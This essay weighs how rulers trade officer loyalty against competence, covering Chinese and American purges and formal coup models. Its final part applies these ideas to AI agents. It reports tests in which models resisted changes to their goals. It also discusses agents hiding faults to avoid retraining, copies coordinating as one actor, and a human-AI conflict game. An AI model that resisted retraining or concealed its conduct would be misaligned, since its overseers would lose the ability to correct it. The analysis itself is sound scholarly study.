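A ruler who doesn't trust promotion boards can promote his relatives, his neighbours or members of his ethnic group. Shared origin is easy to see, and officers from the ruler's group often expect to lose their posts if he falls. In *When Soldiers Rebel* (2018), a book on African armies, the political scientist Kristen Harkness argued that this practice causes coups. When a ruler begins to fill a mixed officer corps with his own people, the other officers can see that their careers are ending, and they may attempt a coup while they still command troops. Once one group controls the army, its officers have a reason to keep anyone from another group out of office.

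In Sierra Leone and Burundi, as with the Mamluks, officers who were loyal to a patron or a group were dangerous to the next leader. Albert Margai, who became prime minister of Sierra Leone in 1964, promoted officers from his own Mende people. He lost the 1967 election to Siaka Stevens. Shortly after Stevens took the oath, the army's commander, David Lansana, who was also Mende, had him arrested. In Burundi, soldiers from a mostly Tutsi army killed the country's first elected Hutu president in October 1993, about three months after he took office.

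Some rulers use ethnicity more selectively. *How the Party Commands the Gun* (Mattingly 2022) cites research by Mai Hassan, who found that Kenyan presidents post officers of their own ethnic group to regions where they plan to use force against opponents. It also cites a study of Argentina under dictatorship, in which Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel found that the least capable officers joined the secret police. Their poor prospects elsewhere helped make them loyal.

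### Whom Chinese leaders promote

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, which controls it through the Central Military Commission. *Gray Dragons* (Wuthnow, 2022), a study of more than 300 biographies of senior Chinese officers, explains that the army's political department recommends candidates for promotion and that Xi Jinping, as the commission's chairman, has to approve them. The army also moves officers between regions to prevent patronage networks. Most senior officers had waited their turn through careers of more than forty years.

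To find out which officers the leaders favour, Mattingly collected the career records of 1,231 officers, covering more than 10,000 appointments, and concentrated on 674 who held senior posts between 1978 and 2019. He counted an officer as tied to a leader if both had served in the same military region or district at the same time. Xi built such ties as a provincial official, when he sat on committees with local commanders and found money for their barracks. Two of the six officers he made full generals near the start of his term, Cai Yingting and Qu Changde, had held posts in the regional command while he worked in the region.

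Mattingly used a degree or military academy training, and combat experience after 1949, as rough signs of professional skill. He then compared officers' chances of becoming full members of the Central Committee, the body of about 200 people that helps choose the party's leaders.

| Officer's background | Joined the committee without it | Joined with it | Difference, in points | Difference after controls |
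|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21.3% | 40.6% | 19.3 | 15.3 |
| College or academy training | 15.7% | 29.1% | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Combat experience | 19.1% | 50.0% | 30.9 | 23.8 |

The results for promotion to a full general's post are nearly the same. Mattingly concludes that loyalty to individual leaders is the top concern, but combat experience affected promotion more than a tie to a leader did. A leader may also promote an officer he has worked with because he knows how good the officer is, not just because he expects loyalty.

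His more original claim is that the balance shifts with the kind of danger. He identifies two periods of domestic threat, the first around the mass protests and leadership splits of 1987 and 1989 and the second around the fall of Xi's rival Bo Xilai in 2012. In those periods, 39 per cent of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21 per cent in quiet times. The main foreign threat came in the late 1990s, when China and the United States nearly clashed over Taiwan. At that time, 23 per cent of these generals had fought in Vietnam, compared with 6 per cent at other times.

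These are large shifts, but the evidence for them comes from just three party congresses. Xi took over at the 2012 congress, and a new leader might bring in his own people even if he didn't feel threatened. Age may explain part of the rise in combat veterans. Officers in the study became deputy commanders at 55 on average, and a man who was 37 when China invaded Vietnam in 1979 turned 55 in 1997. The theory also makes no prediction for a leader who faces serious threats at home and abroad at the same time.

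In the Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, Mattingly later extended the data to more than 12,000 appointments. Under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, a tie to a general on the Central Military Commission strongly predicted promotion, and corruption trials later revealed that officers had systematically paid patrons to advance them. Under Xi, a tie to one of the commission's vice-chairmen no longer helps, but a tie to Xi does. Mattingly thinks this change has probably secured the army's loyalty to Xi and, on balance, made it more professional.

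### The Chinese purges

Xi has since removed many of the officers at the top of this system. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 senior officers he has purged, or may have purged, since 2022.

In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of two members of the Central Military Commission. Zhang Youxia, its vice-chairman, was the son of a close friend of Xi's father and was widely regarded as Xi's closest ally in the army. Liu Zhenli was chief of the joint staff. Both lost their seats on 28 August, leaving two active members on a commission that once had seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). On 21 September the party leadership expelled them from the party and the army. According to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals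 from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026), the official charges were that they had "formed cliques and factions", been disloyal to the party and taken exceptionally large sums.

Xi has been slow to replace the people he removed. In July he promoted two officers to full general, which raised the number on active service from four to six. One was Wang Gang, the new air force commander. The other, Zhang Shuguang, had spent most of his career in the army's discipline inspection system. The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* (2026) interprets Zhang's promotion as a sign that Xi puts control of the army before any major operation. Many other senior posts appear to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

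The commission's one remaining general, Zhang Shengmin, is also a discipline official. The party raised him to the Politburo, its top governing body, on 29 October. *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (Wu, 2026) reports an estimate that 74 per cent of members attended that meeting, the lowest rate since Mao Zedong's time. According to the latest information as of December 2026, the commission still has five empty seats, which the security scholar James Char does not expect Xi to fill until the party congress in late 2027.

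Xi had chaired the commission since 2012, so these men held their posts with his approval. If the charges are true, neither his approval nor a personal tie secured their loyalty; if the charges are a pretext, loyalty did not protect them. Outsiders can't tell which, but either way the purges count against Mattingly's suggestion that ties to Xi had resolved the problem of loyalty. The purges needn't mean that Xi is weak. Koga found that dictators purge officers when those officers are least able to resist, and Char thinks the removal of Zhang Youxia's protégés has strengthened Xi's position.

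### What is known about readiness

The purges have left posts vacant and deprived the army of experience. Zhang Youxia was the most senior Chinese officer who had seen combat, in the 1979 border war with Vietnam, although at 76 he would not have served much longer. The army has still kept up its weapons tests and complex exercises, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026).

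Almost everything else is conjecture, because China has not fought a war since 1979. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) drew partly on interviews with foreign military personnel who deal with Chinese forces at sea and in the air for *Peace Disease*. They judge that the purges would probably reduce combat effectiveness, and say it is unclear whether Xi is choosing replacements for skill or loyalty.

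In *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, Yang (2026) expects officers to censor themselves and distrust one another. Liu Zhenli fell from power even though he had kept a low profile and concentrated on military matters. Cases like his give officers less reason to do good work, as arbitrary dismissals do in Feaver's model. Yang's argument is plausible, but Yang infers how officers feel from what has happened to their colleagues.

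Analysts disagree about whether the purges make a war over Taiwan more likely. John Culver, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by KEYT, thinks Xi's evident lack of faith in his army helps deter an invasion, though he adds that China could still punish Taiwan in ways that don't need close coordination between commands. A former American admiral and an Asia Society analyst told The Cipher Brief that the new generals will be afraid to bring Xi bad news, and may tell him that invasion plans are ready when they are not. The two views differ on whether Xi will know how weak his army is.

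The purges could also help. Tian Shichen, a former Chinese defence ministry official, says that removing corrupt officers strengthens an army. In Lin, Hart and colleagues' collection of expert views, *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), Wuthnow similarly suggests that short-term disruption could eventually produce a more powerful force. If some officers bought their ranks, almost any other way of choosing their replacements would be an improvement. I think the high command will most likely work badly for several years. How good it is after that depends on how Xi chooses the new generals, which is what outsiders know least about.

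### American officers since 2025

In February 2025 Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Charles Q. Brown, sixteen months into a four-year term. He chose Dan Caine, a retired three-star general who had held none of the posts the law normally requires of a chairman, as the replacement. The law lets the president waive that requirement, and the Senate confirmed Caine in April 2025. By the summer of 2026 at least 20 generals, admirals and civilian defence leaders had left or lost their jobs under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to CBS News' *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*.

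Hegseth has also intervened in lower-level promotions, which boards normally decide. *Pete Hegseth Blocks Six Army Officers From Two-Star General Promotions* (Scott, 2026) reports that he took at least six names off an Army promotion list. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals by firing people or cutting their positions. Two months later, neither his office nor the services would say whether they were meeting his 20 per cent target (Myers, 2026, *Is the Defense Department really cutting 20% of its generals?*). So as of December 2026, nobody outside the Pentagon can say how large the cut is, or how much of it came from dismissals rather than abolished posts.

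The administration has a serious case. Officers have no right to a command, and if a president had to keep the generals his predecessor chose, an election would change the government without changing who runs the army. Hegseth also argues that there are too many generals. He told the Senate in January 2025 that the country had won the Second World War with seven four-star generals and now had 44. He says that earlier leaders promoted officers because of their race or sex, and that he is removing politics from the system. Large removals also have a precedent. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, forced out hundreds of officers he thought too old or too slow.

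Most critics accept that a president may dismiss a general, but they object to the grounds. Marshall removed officers he expected to fail in battle, whereas Hegseth has said that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer work there (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department ... no longer work here"*). If officers' careers depend on their views, ambitious officers will learn to adopt the approved views or pretend to hold them.

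A government need not remove many people to teach officers that frank advice is risky. Suppose a colonel believes that giving it carries a 5 per cent risk each year of ending his career. Over ten years, that risk compounds to 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. In August 2025 Hegseth dismissed Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, two months after a leaked assessment by the agency had contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. Kruse may or may not have been dismissed because of the assessment, but other intelligence officers can suspect that he was.

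Nobody has yet shown that American officers have changed their advice, and this would be hard to show because most advice is secret. The prediction about parties is easier to check. The next president will inherit generals whom Trump and Hegseth selected. If the new president keeps them and they serve well, the critics will have been too pessimistic. If the new president replaces them because of doubts about their loyalty, as each new Ayyubid sultan replaced the mamluks he inherited, majors will start to plan their careers around elections.

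## Whether a stronger army is a greater danger to its government

A ruler who picks generals for loyalty usually gets a weaker army, and he may think that the weakness makes him safer. This belief fits the conventional view of the guardianship dilemma, which holds that a government threatened by a foreign army or a rebellion must either arm and risk a coup or stay weak and risk defeat. Costa Rica chose to stay weak and abolished its army in 1948. Muammar Qaddafi, who had himself come to power in a coup, kept an army in Libya but deliberately limited its power.

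On this view, a ruler is in most danger from his generals when his enemies are strongest. Recent theorists have found reasons to doubt this, but they disagree about what makes an able army dangerous.

### Why a ruler might want a mediocre general

Gehlbach, who is working on a model of how dictators deal with their right-hand men, credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's 2011 paper *Dictators and Their Viziers* with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the paper, a vizier is the subordinate who guards a dictator against his enemies. A competent vizier can tell a strong enemy from a weak one, so he doesn't waste resources on false alarms, but he also knows when he would gain by changing sides.

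An example with invented numbers shows why an able vizier costs more to keep loyal. Suppose half of a ruler's enemies are strong and would win 80 per cent of the time if the vizier joined them, while the other half are weak and would win 20 per cent of the time. The vizier gains 100 by joining a winner and loses 100 by joining a loser. An able vizier who recognises a strong enemy expects to gain 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 from treason, so the ruler has to pay him at least 60 to stay. A dull vizier can't tell which kind of enemy he faces, so he puts the chance of success at 50 per cent, expects to gain nothing from treason, and will stay loyal for almost nothing.

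The result depends on a narrow idea of competence. McMahon and Slantchev object that the model's able vizier is better informed than a dull one but no better at beating the enemy. If hiring a dull vizier also made defeat more likely, the saving on his pay would be much less attractive. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two people who built the model called it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates.

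In a later model by Egorov and Sonin, rulers prefer loyalty for a different reason. Repression makes a ruler less likely to fall but gives him more to lose if he does, so he cares more about loyalty and less about competence. Egorov and Sonin use this to explain disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, which better-informed subordinates could not stop.

### The usurper inherits the enemy

McMahon and Slantchev's main objection to the conventional view is that a general who seizes power still has to deal with the enemy he was hired to fight. Their model has five quantities:

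- θ is the general's competence, on a scale where the ruler's own is 1.
- *m* is the military resources that the ruler gives him. The army's strength is θ*m*.
- *b* is what the general gets from the existing order, on a scale from 0 (death or prison) to 1 (ruling the country himself).
- *c* is what a coup attempt costs him, whether or not it succeeds.
- *T* is the strength of the outside threat.

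The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1). The army defeats the outside threat with probability θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*). The general first decides whether to attempt a coup, and then the threat arrives. If it wins, he gets nothing, whether he was still a general or had made himself ruler. He therefore stays loyal when

*b* × θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*) ≥ [θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1)] × [θ*m*/(θ*m* + *T*)] − *c*.

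The left side is what loyalty is worth to him and the right side is what a coup is worth. Rearranging gives

*T* ≥ (θ*m*/*c*) × [θ*m*/(θ*m* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

The right side is now the smallest threat that keeps him loyal. If it is negative, he is loyal even without a threat.

A dangerous enemy makes both jobs worth less to the general, since he may not live to enjoy either. This also shrinks what he would gain from a coup, which is the difference in value between the two jobs. What he loses by staging the coup stays the same, because he loses it before the enemy arrives. Once the threat is large enough, that loss outweighs the gain.

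Suppose an army has a strength of 3, and its general values his position at 0.4 and would lose 0.1 by staging a coup. The coup would succeed 75 per cent of the time. The threshold is (3/0.1) × (0.75 − 0.5) = 7.5.

| Army's strength (θ*m*) | General's benefit (*b*) | Cost of a coup (*c*) | Smallest threat that keeps him loyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.25 |
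| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 21.4 |

Doubling the cost of a coup cuts the threshold by more than two thirds, which suggests how much rulers gain from making plotting more dangerous. Doubling the army's strength nearly triples the threshold. If the threat stays the same, then, a stronger army is more dangerous, as the conventional view holds. But rulers usually strengthen their armies because the threat has grown, and a greater threat makes a strong army safer to have.

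A ruler who knows the threat can work out the strongest army that would stay loyal and build nothing stronger. He then never faces a coup, though his army may be too weak for the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs for *b* = 0.25, *c* = 0.3 and a general sixteen times as able as the ruler. With those values, the ruler has to keep his army weaker than he would like when the threat is 1, but not when it is 4. At a threat of 1, he would like an army with a strength of 3, given what it costs, but any army stronger than about 2.19 would overthrow him. At a threat of 4, he would like a strength of 4 and could safely go up to 4.48.

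These results depend on *c* being greater than zero. If it were zero, the general would simply compare his chance of success with his present benefit, and the size of the threat would make no difference. The model also assumes that he would fight the enemy exactly as well after a coup as before it, and could not make peace instead.

Mali's 2012 coup is a problem for that last assumption. In March of that year, soldiers overthrew President Amadou Toumani Touré during a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. McMahon and Slantchev cite the case to show that a threat outlasts a coup, and the rebels did take the main northern towns within about two weeks. But the threat also helped to cause the coup. The soldiers had mutinied because they thought the government was mismanaging the war and sending them to fight without enough weapons. An officer who thinks his president is losing a war may expect the army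 to have a better chance against the enemy without him.

### Able generals with small armies

In this model, an army's strength is its general's ability multiplied by his resources, and only that product matters. A ruler who fears an army with a strength of 6 could halve it by hiring a general half as able or by giving the current one half the resources. Because resources cost money and ability is free, the ruler should always hire the most able general he can find and limit the general's resources. People who deploy AI agents can likewise limit either an agent's ability or what it can access.

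Egorov and Sonin reach the opposite conclusion because competence in their model is skill at judging when treason is worthwhile, whereas in McMahon and Slantchev's it is skill at fighting. Real generals have some of both, so neither conclusion can be completely right. McMahon and Slantchev also assume that the ruler can see who is able, and that the privileged groups he trusts contain enough able people. They think this second assumption usually holds because privileged people get better schooling. That is plausible for a handful of commands but less so for a whole officer corps.

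McMahon and Slantchev test their conclusion on Saddam Hussein, who is usually cited as a ruler who chose loyalty over skill. When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, many of his loyal officers turned out to be incompetent, and their slow advance gave the Iranians time to recover. Saddam replaced many of them and the army improved. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that he ever meant to sacrifice skill, because he seems to have believed his regime's slogan that the good military man is the good Baathist.

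Saddam kept most of his high command after the war ended in 1988. If rulers valued competence only while they were under threat, he should have got rid of his able generals then. McMahon and Slantchev traced the 27 people, apart from Saddam, who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. By 1990 or 1991, eleven had the same job, eight had won promotion, two had retired and two had died. There was no information about the other four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive, or 76 per cent.

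This is better evidence than the usual anecdotes, but it covers only about two years. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so Saddam may have kept good generals because he expected to need them. One of the two deaths is also suspicious, because many Iraqis believed Saddam had arranged the 1989 helicopter crash that killed Adnan Khairallah, the popular defence minister.

### When only the general knows the threat

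McMahon and Slantchev argue that there are so many coups because rulers can't always find a safe size for the army. Generals usually know more about the enemy than rulers do, since studying the enemy is part of their job. The ruler therefore has to choose the army's size before he knows how strong it should be.

Suppose, using the values from the paper's graphs, that the threat is either 1 or 4 and only the general knows which. The ruler can build an army of 2.19, which is safe in both cases, or an army of 4, which suits the larger threat.

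| Army's strength | If the threat is 1 | If the threat is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | General is loyal; ruler survives 69% of the time | General is loyal; ruler survives 35% of the time |
| 4 | General attempts a coup; ruler survives 4% of the time | General is loyal; ruler survives 50% of the time |

The 4 per cent is so low because the ruler has to defeat the coup and then face the enemy without his general. If he cares only about survival, the larger army is worth the risk only when he thinks the chance that the threat is small is below about 18 per cent. Counting the larger army's cost would lower that figure. Most rulers in this position will underfund their defences, and those who don't will sometimes lose power to an army they built for an enemy that turned out to be weak.

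On this account, coups come from disagreement about threats, not from the threats themselves. The account also implies that a general who wants power has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A sensible ruler will expect this, so honest warnings lose some of their value too.

Two studies that McMahon and Slantchev cite found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. This fits their theory, because during a war the government and the army both have little doubt that the threat is serious. But simpler explanations fit equally well, since officers at the front have less opportunity to plot and people tend to rally round a government in a crisis. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that they can't directly measure disagreement between the government and the army about the threat. They suggest using how long a country has been at peace as a substitute, but a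 long peace also gives officers more opportunity to plot.

### An army that can outlive its ruler

McMahon and Slantchev assume that a general gets nothing if the enemy wins. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, drops that assumption and gets a quite different result. He points out that an army facing a popular uprising or a rebellion can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by standing aside and letting the ruler fall. A competent army often survives a change of regime intact, so it has little reason to fight hard for the old one. Paine thinks dictators fear an army standing aside more than they fear a coup. A less able army with personal ties to the ruler is more likely to fight because it would probably fall with him.

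Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* contains the condition under which a competent army fights. In simpler notation, let *v* be what the present ruler is worth to the army, *r* what it would get under the new regime if it stood aside, and *p* its chance of winning if it fights. If it fights and loses, it gets only a fraction *g* of *r*. Leaving coups aside, it fights when

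*v* ≥ *r* × [(1 − *g*)/*p* + *g*].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the army would win 80 per cent of the time and would keep half of *r* if it fought and lost. The condition becomes *v* ≥ 1.125*r*. Moderate opponents, who would leave the officers in their posts, might offer an *r* of 0.6, so the army would fight only if *v* were at least 0.675. Revolutionaries who want to destroy the old elite might offer only 0.1, so the army would fight if *v* were at least about 0.11.

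The ruler doesn't know how much his army values him. If *v* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the competent army saves him 26 per cent of the time against the moderates and 71 per cent against the revolutionaries. A personal army that fights 90 per cent of the time but wins only half its battles saves him 45 per cent of the time against either, so he is better off with it against moderates and with the competent army against revolutionaries.

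Paine agrees with Egorov and Sonin that rulers often prefer less able agents, and with McMahon and Slantchev that some threats make able armies loyal. But he disagrees with McMahon and Slantchev about which threats do this. In his account, a very strong opposition that promised to keep every general in his job would frighten the ruler without making the army any more loyal.

Egypt in 2011 fits this well, since the generals kept their businesses after Hosni Mubarak fell. Iran in 1979 fits less well. On 11 February the Shah's large and well-equipped army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy collapsed the same day. Within a week the revolutionaries had begun executing generals. Either the generals had badly misjudged their prospects under the new regime, which would support Paine, or they thought their conscripts would not fight even if ordered to, which would not support him.

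His model also casts doubt on research that measures danger by counting coups, because a dictator who faces no coups may have an army that is waiting for somebody else to remove him. As an able army's prospects under a new regime improve, the ruler's chance of survival falls until he switches to a personal army. The risk of a coup rises at first, but it can then drop to zero because the able army would now rather stand aside than seize power. The risk jumps up again when the ruler makes the switch.

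### What coup-proofing costs in war

Theorists disagree about whether rulers should weaken their armies, but there is good evidence that many do and their soldiers suffer for it. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) collects examples from Africa and the Middle East. Qaddafi kept rotating his commanders without warning, even during Libya's war in Chad, and had to improvise divisional commands in the field. His forces there never carried out a tactical counterattack. In Zaire, Mobutu Sese Seko had some of his ablest soldiers killed and set up so many rival units that they could barely communicate. Just before a rebel invasion in 1977, the air force accidentally bombed its own troops. Mobutu refused to send his best units away from the capital, even when rebels were marching across the country to overthrow him.

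Poor countries with bad armies may also have more coups, so examples like these can't show that coup-proofing weakened their armies. Caitlin Talmadge offers more convincing evidence in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), which compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iran with Iraq. She examined how each army promoted officers, trained, organised command and shared information, and then how well its units fought.

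South Vietnam had American equipment and was no poorer than the North, but its rulers feared their own officers, promoted them for loyalty and kept the chain of command confused. Most of its units fought badly, though the 1st Division, which had able commanders and trained seriously, fought well. In the Iran-Iraq war, after Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, Saddam let some units train hard, promote on merit and use their own judgement, and in April 1988 they retook the peninsula in less than two days. By then Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using poison gas, so better organisation explains only part of the victory. Still, Talmadge's comparisons within each country rule out national wealth or culture as the whole explanation for how well an army fights.

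Iraq fits McMahon and Slantchev's argument, and they also say that Saddam could loosen his control of the army because it was fighting for the survival of the state. South Vietnam does not fit, because it faced a dangerous enemy throughout, yet its generals overthrew and killed President Ngo Dinh Diem in November 1963 and staged several more coups in the next two years. A defender could reply that the generals expected the United States to protect whoever was in power, and that American officials had encouraged the first coup. In that case, *T* should mean the threat that remains after allies have helped. This amendment is reasonable, but it makes *T* much harder to measure and easier to adjust after the fact.

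If foreign threats keep generals loyal, a ruler who fears his army has a reason to start a dispute abroad. Powell tested a similar idea with data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2000. His measure of coup risk combines recent coup attempts, the strength of civil society and the regime's legitimacy. A high-risk country (the 80th percentile) was 72 per cent more likely to start a military dispute than a low-risk one (the 20th percentile), and 150 per cent more likely to start a war.

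Among countries at high risk of a coup, those with many separate military organisations had a 0.32 per cent yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given country, compared with 1.1 per cent for those with few. Powell gives two reasons. A ruler protected by rival forces has less need of a foreign distraction, and an army weakened by coup-proofing is less able to provide one. His figures can't fully separate these explanations, but in the most heavily coup-proofed countries a higher risk of a coup went with fewer disputes, which suggests that these rulers knew how badly their armies would fight.

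In autocracies at high risk of a coup, higher spending per soldier cut the yearly chance of starting a dispute from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent, but in democracies it raised the chance from 0.14 to 1.5 per cent. Powell argues that journalists and legislatures make democracies spend the money on fighting power, whereas autocrats can spend it on keeping officers happy. Zimbabwe, for example, spent nearly 70 per cent of its military budget on officers' allowances. If he is right, a large military budget is weak evidence that an autocrat's army is strong. Powell also counted who started disputes, not who won them, so his results are better evidence of what rulers believed about their armies than of how those armies would have fought.

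## Whether norms, rewards and punishments would work on AI agents

Professional ethics, punishment, pay and promotion all restrain an officer through something he values or fears. Zimbabwe, for example, could try to keep its officers loyal with allowances because officers want money. An AI agent is shaped by training rather than by a childhood and a military academy, so it may lack many of the motives these controls rely on.

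| Human feature | How it restrains an officer | Nearest equivalent in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Career | He wants his next promotion | Training that reinforces whatever its grader scores highly |
| Pay | He could lose his salary and pension | None, since an agent can't legally own anything |
| Family | His relatives could suffer for what he does, or be in the crowd he faces | None |
| Fear of prison | He could lose his freedom | Shutdown or retraining, if the agent acts to avoid them |
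| Reputation | He wants the respect of colleagues and the public | The model's public reputation, though its developer bears the loss |
| Comradeship | He doesn't want to shame or endanger his unit | Other copies of the same model |

Comradeship is the least reassuring of these equivalents. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that copies of one AI system that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. The mamluks' loyalty to one another made them more dangerous to their sultan, and copies of a model might act together more closely than any regiment.

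### Punishing an agent that has nothing to lose

In Feaver's theory, an officer works when the penalty he expects for shirking is greater than what he would gain by it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that AI agents have no innate fear of punishment. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents trained to be loyal only to whoever they work for. Their example, from a US Supreme Court dissent, is a president who orders an elite military unit to assassinate a rival. Human members of the unit would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but AI agents would face no such threat, and loyalty training might teach them to avoid only disloyalty.

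If an AI agent gives no weight to penalties, better oversight won't deter it. In the worked example of Feaver's model, the military gained 10 by shirking. An AI agent in the same position would still gain 10, because its expected penalty would be zero even if detection and punishment were certain. Inspectors could still find out what the agent had done, and its owner could switch it off, but the prospect of this would not affect its behaviour beforehand.

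Training might give an agent a fear that it did not start with. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. The threat of retraining might deter an agent that acts to avoid it, but it would also give that agent a strong reason to hide anything that might lead to retraining. Officers also hide their offences, but prison only confines them, whereas retraining could remove the goals the agent was trying to serve.

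Salib and Goldstein also conclude that punishment would fail, but they assume nearly the opposite kind of agent, one that plans ahead and has long-term goals of its own. Its owner can legally switch it off or retrain it at any time, and will usually want to, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its owner's goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The agent expects to lose everything however it behaves, so the threat of a penalty gives it no further reason to obey. Arbitrary dismissals affect generals in the same way, but less strongly.

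They model the situation as a game between humans and AI, with purely illustrative payoffs. "Attacking" includes anything humans might do to stop the AI from pursuing its goals, such as retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, humans get 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI gets 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither had attacked.

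### Giving an agent something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose to change the incentives by giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They doubt that promising never to switch an AI off would work, because humans would lose roughly what the AI gained, so the AI would have little reason to expect them to keep the promise. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides, and the benefits grow the longer it lasts. In a second set of illustrative payoffs, a successful attack is worth 10 and each round of honest trade is worth 4, so three rounds of trade are worth more than an attack.

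If an AI had income and contracts, a court could fine it or bar it from some kinds of business, as when a lawyer loses his licence. The court could also match the penalty to the offence, which is impossible when the only penalty is shutdown.

The incentive depends on how long the AI expects to be around. If the relationship survives each round with probability *s*, trade is worth 4/(1 − *s*), which is more than 10 only if *s* is above 0.6. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of being replaced after each round expects about 13.3 from trade and keeps to its contracts, while one with a 50 per cent chance expects only 8 and attacks. Software companies routinely retire old versions, so property would be a weak incentive unless it could go on serving the AI's goals after the AI was replaced. Even with rights, each side will attack if it expects the other to.

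Humans would also have to offer an AI more to keep the peace as it became more powerful. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side could then expect to get 40 per cent of the original resources from war, and would prefer any settlement that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from war, and humans would have to offer more than that. The loyalty wage for officers likewise rises as a coup becomes more likely to succeed. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to settle.

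They also accept that rights would let AIs accumulate wealth and power. They answer that rights matter only for moderately powerful AIs, because humans can control weaker ones anyway and could not stop stronger ones. Their model predicts conflict with moderately powerful AIs without rights, so granting rights can only prevent or delay the conflict. A delay could make things worse if the AI grew stronger in the meantime. They therefore suggest forbidding AIs to invest in weapons and political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight.

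This answer depends on the prediction that conflict is otherwise close to certain. If humans could safely control many of these AIs by limiting what they can access, letting them own property would create a new danger. No one has tried the proposal, and the case for it rests on the model and on analogies with trade between people and between countries.

Under the proposal, an agent could still be given control of assets it doesn't own. An officer owns his salary but not his tanks, and an agent could likewise own its earnings while its employer kept ownership of the payment account and the warehouse robots. But Salib and Goldstein would let AIs contract with anyone willing, and AIs could spend their earnings on data and computing power that made them more capable. A modern colonel can't use his pension to raise a second brigade. An AI that could do the equivalent would be more like a *condottiere*,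 or an army with its own businesses, than a salaried officer.

Salib and Goldstein respond to the fear that AI rights would be impossible to take back by saying that people would probably unite to override those rights if some AIs did something frightening. That makes the proposal safer for humans but weakens the incentive for AIs to obey the law, because a law-abiding AI could lose all its rights over another AI's crime.

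### Written codes for models

The alternative to an outside incentive is to give the agent its own motive to comply. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want agents in high-stakes work to have "a strong motivation to obey the law" among their basic drives. Their disagreement with Salib and Goldstein is much like the one between Huntington and Feaver.

AI companies already write codes of conduct for their models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reorganised its code, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations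 the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring how to teach models why the principles matter.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. As THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

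OpenAI's approach resembles officer education, which also tries to prepare people for situations their orders don't cover. Microsoft's draft is closer to a set of standing orders. Both codes are more explicit than most of what officers learn about obedience, and outsiders can compare a model's conduct with the published text. But an officer learns his code over many years, among colleagues who think less of him if they see him break it, while a model learns from examples and scores. The mamluks showed that even intensive training can produce loyalty to something the trainer didn't intend.

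Models can already discuss rules and ethics fluently, but it matters more whether they apply them during a difficult task, when breaking a rule would help them complete it.

### A model that judged the attack harmful and attacked

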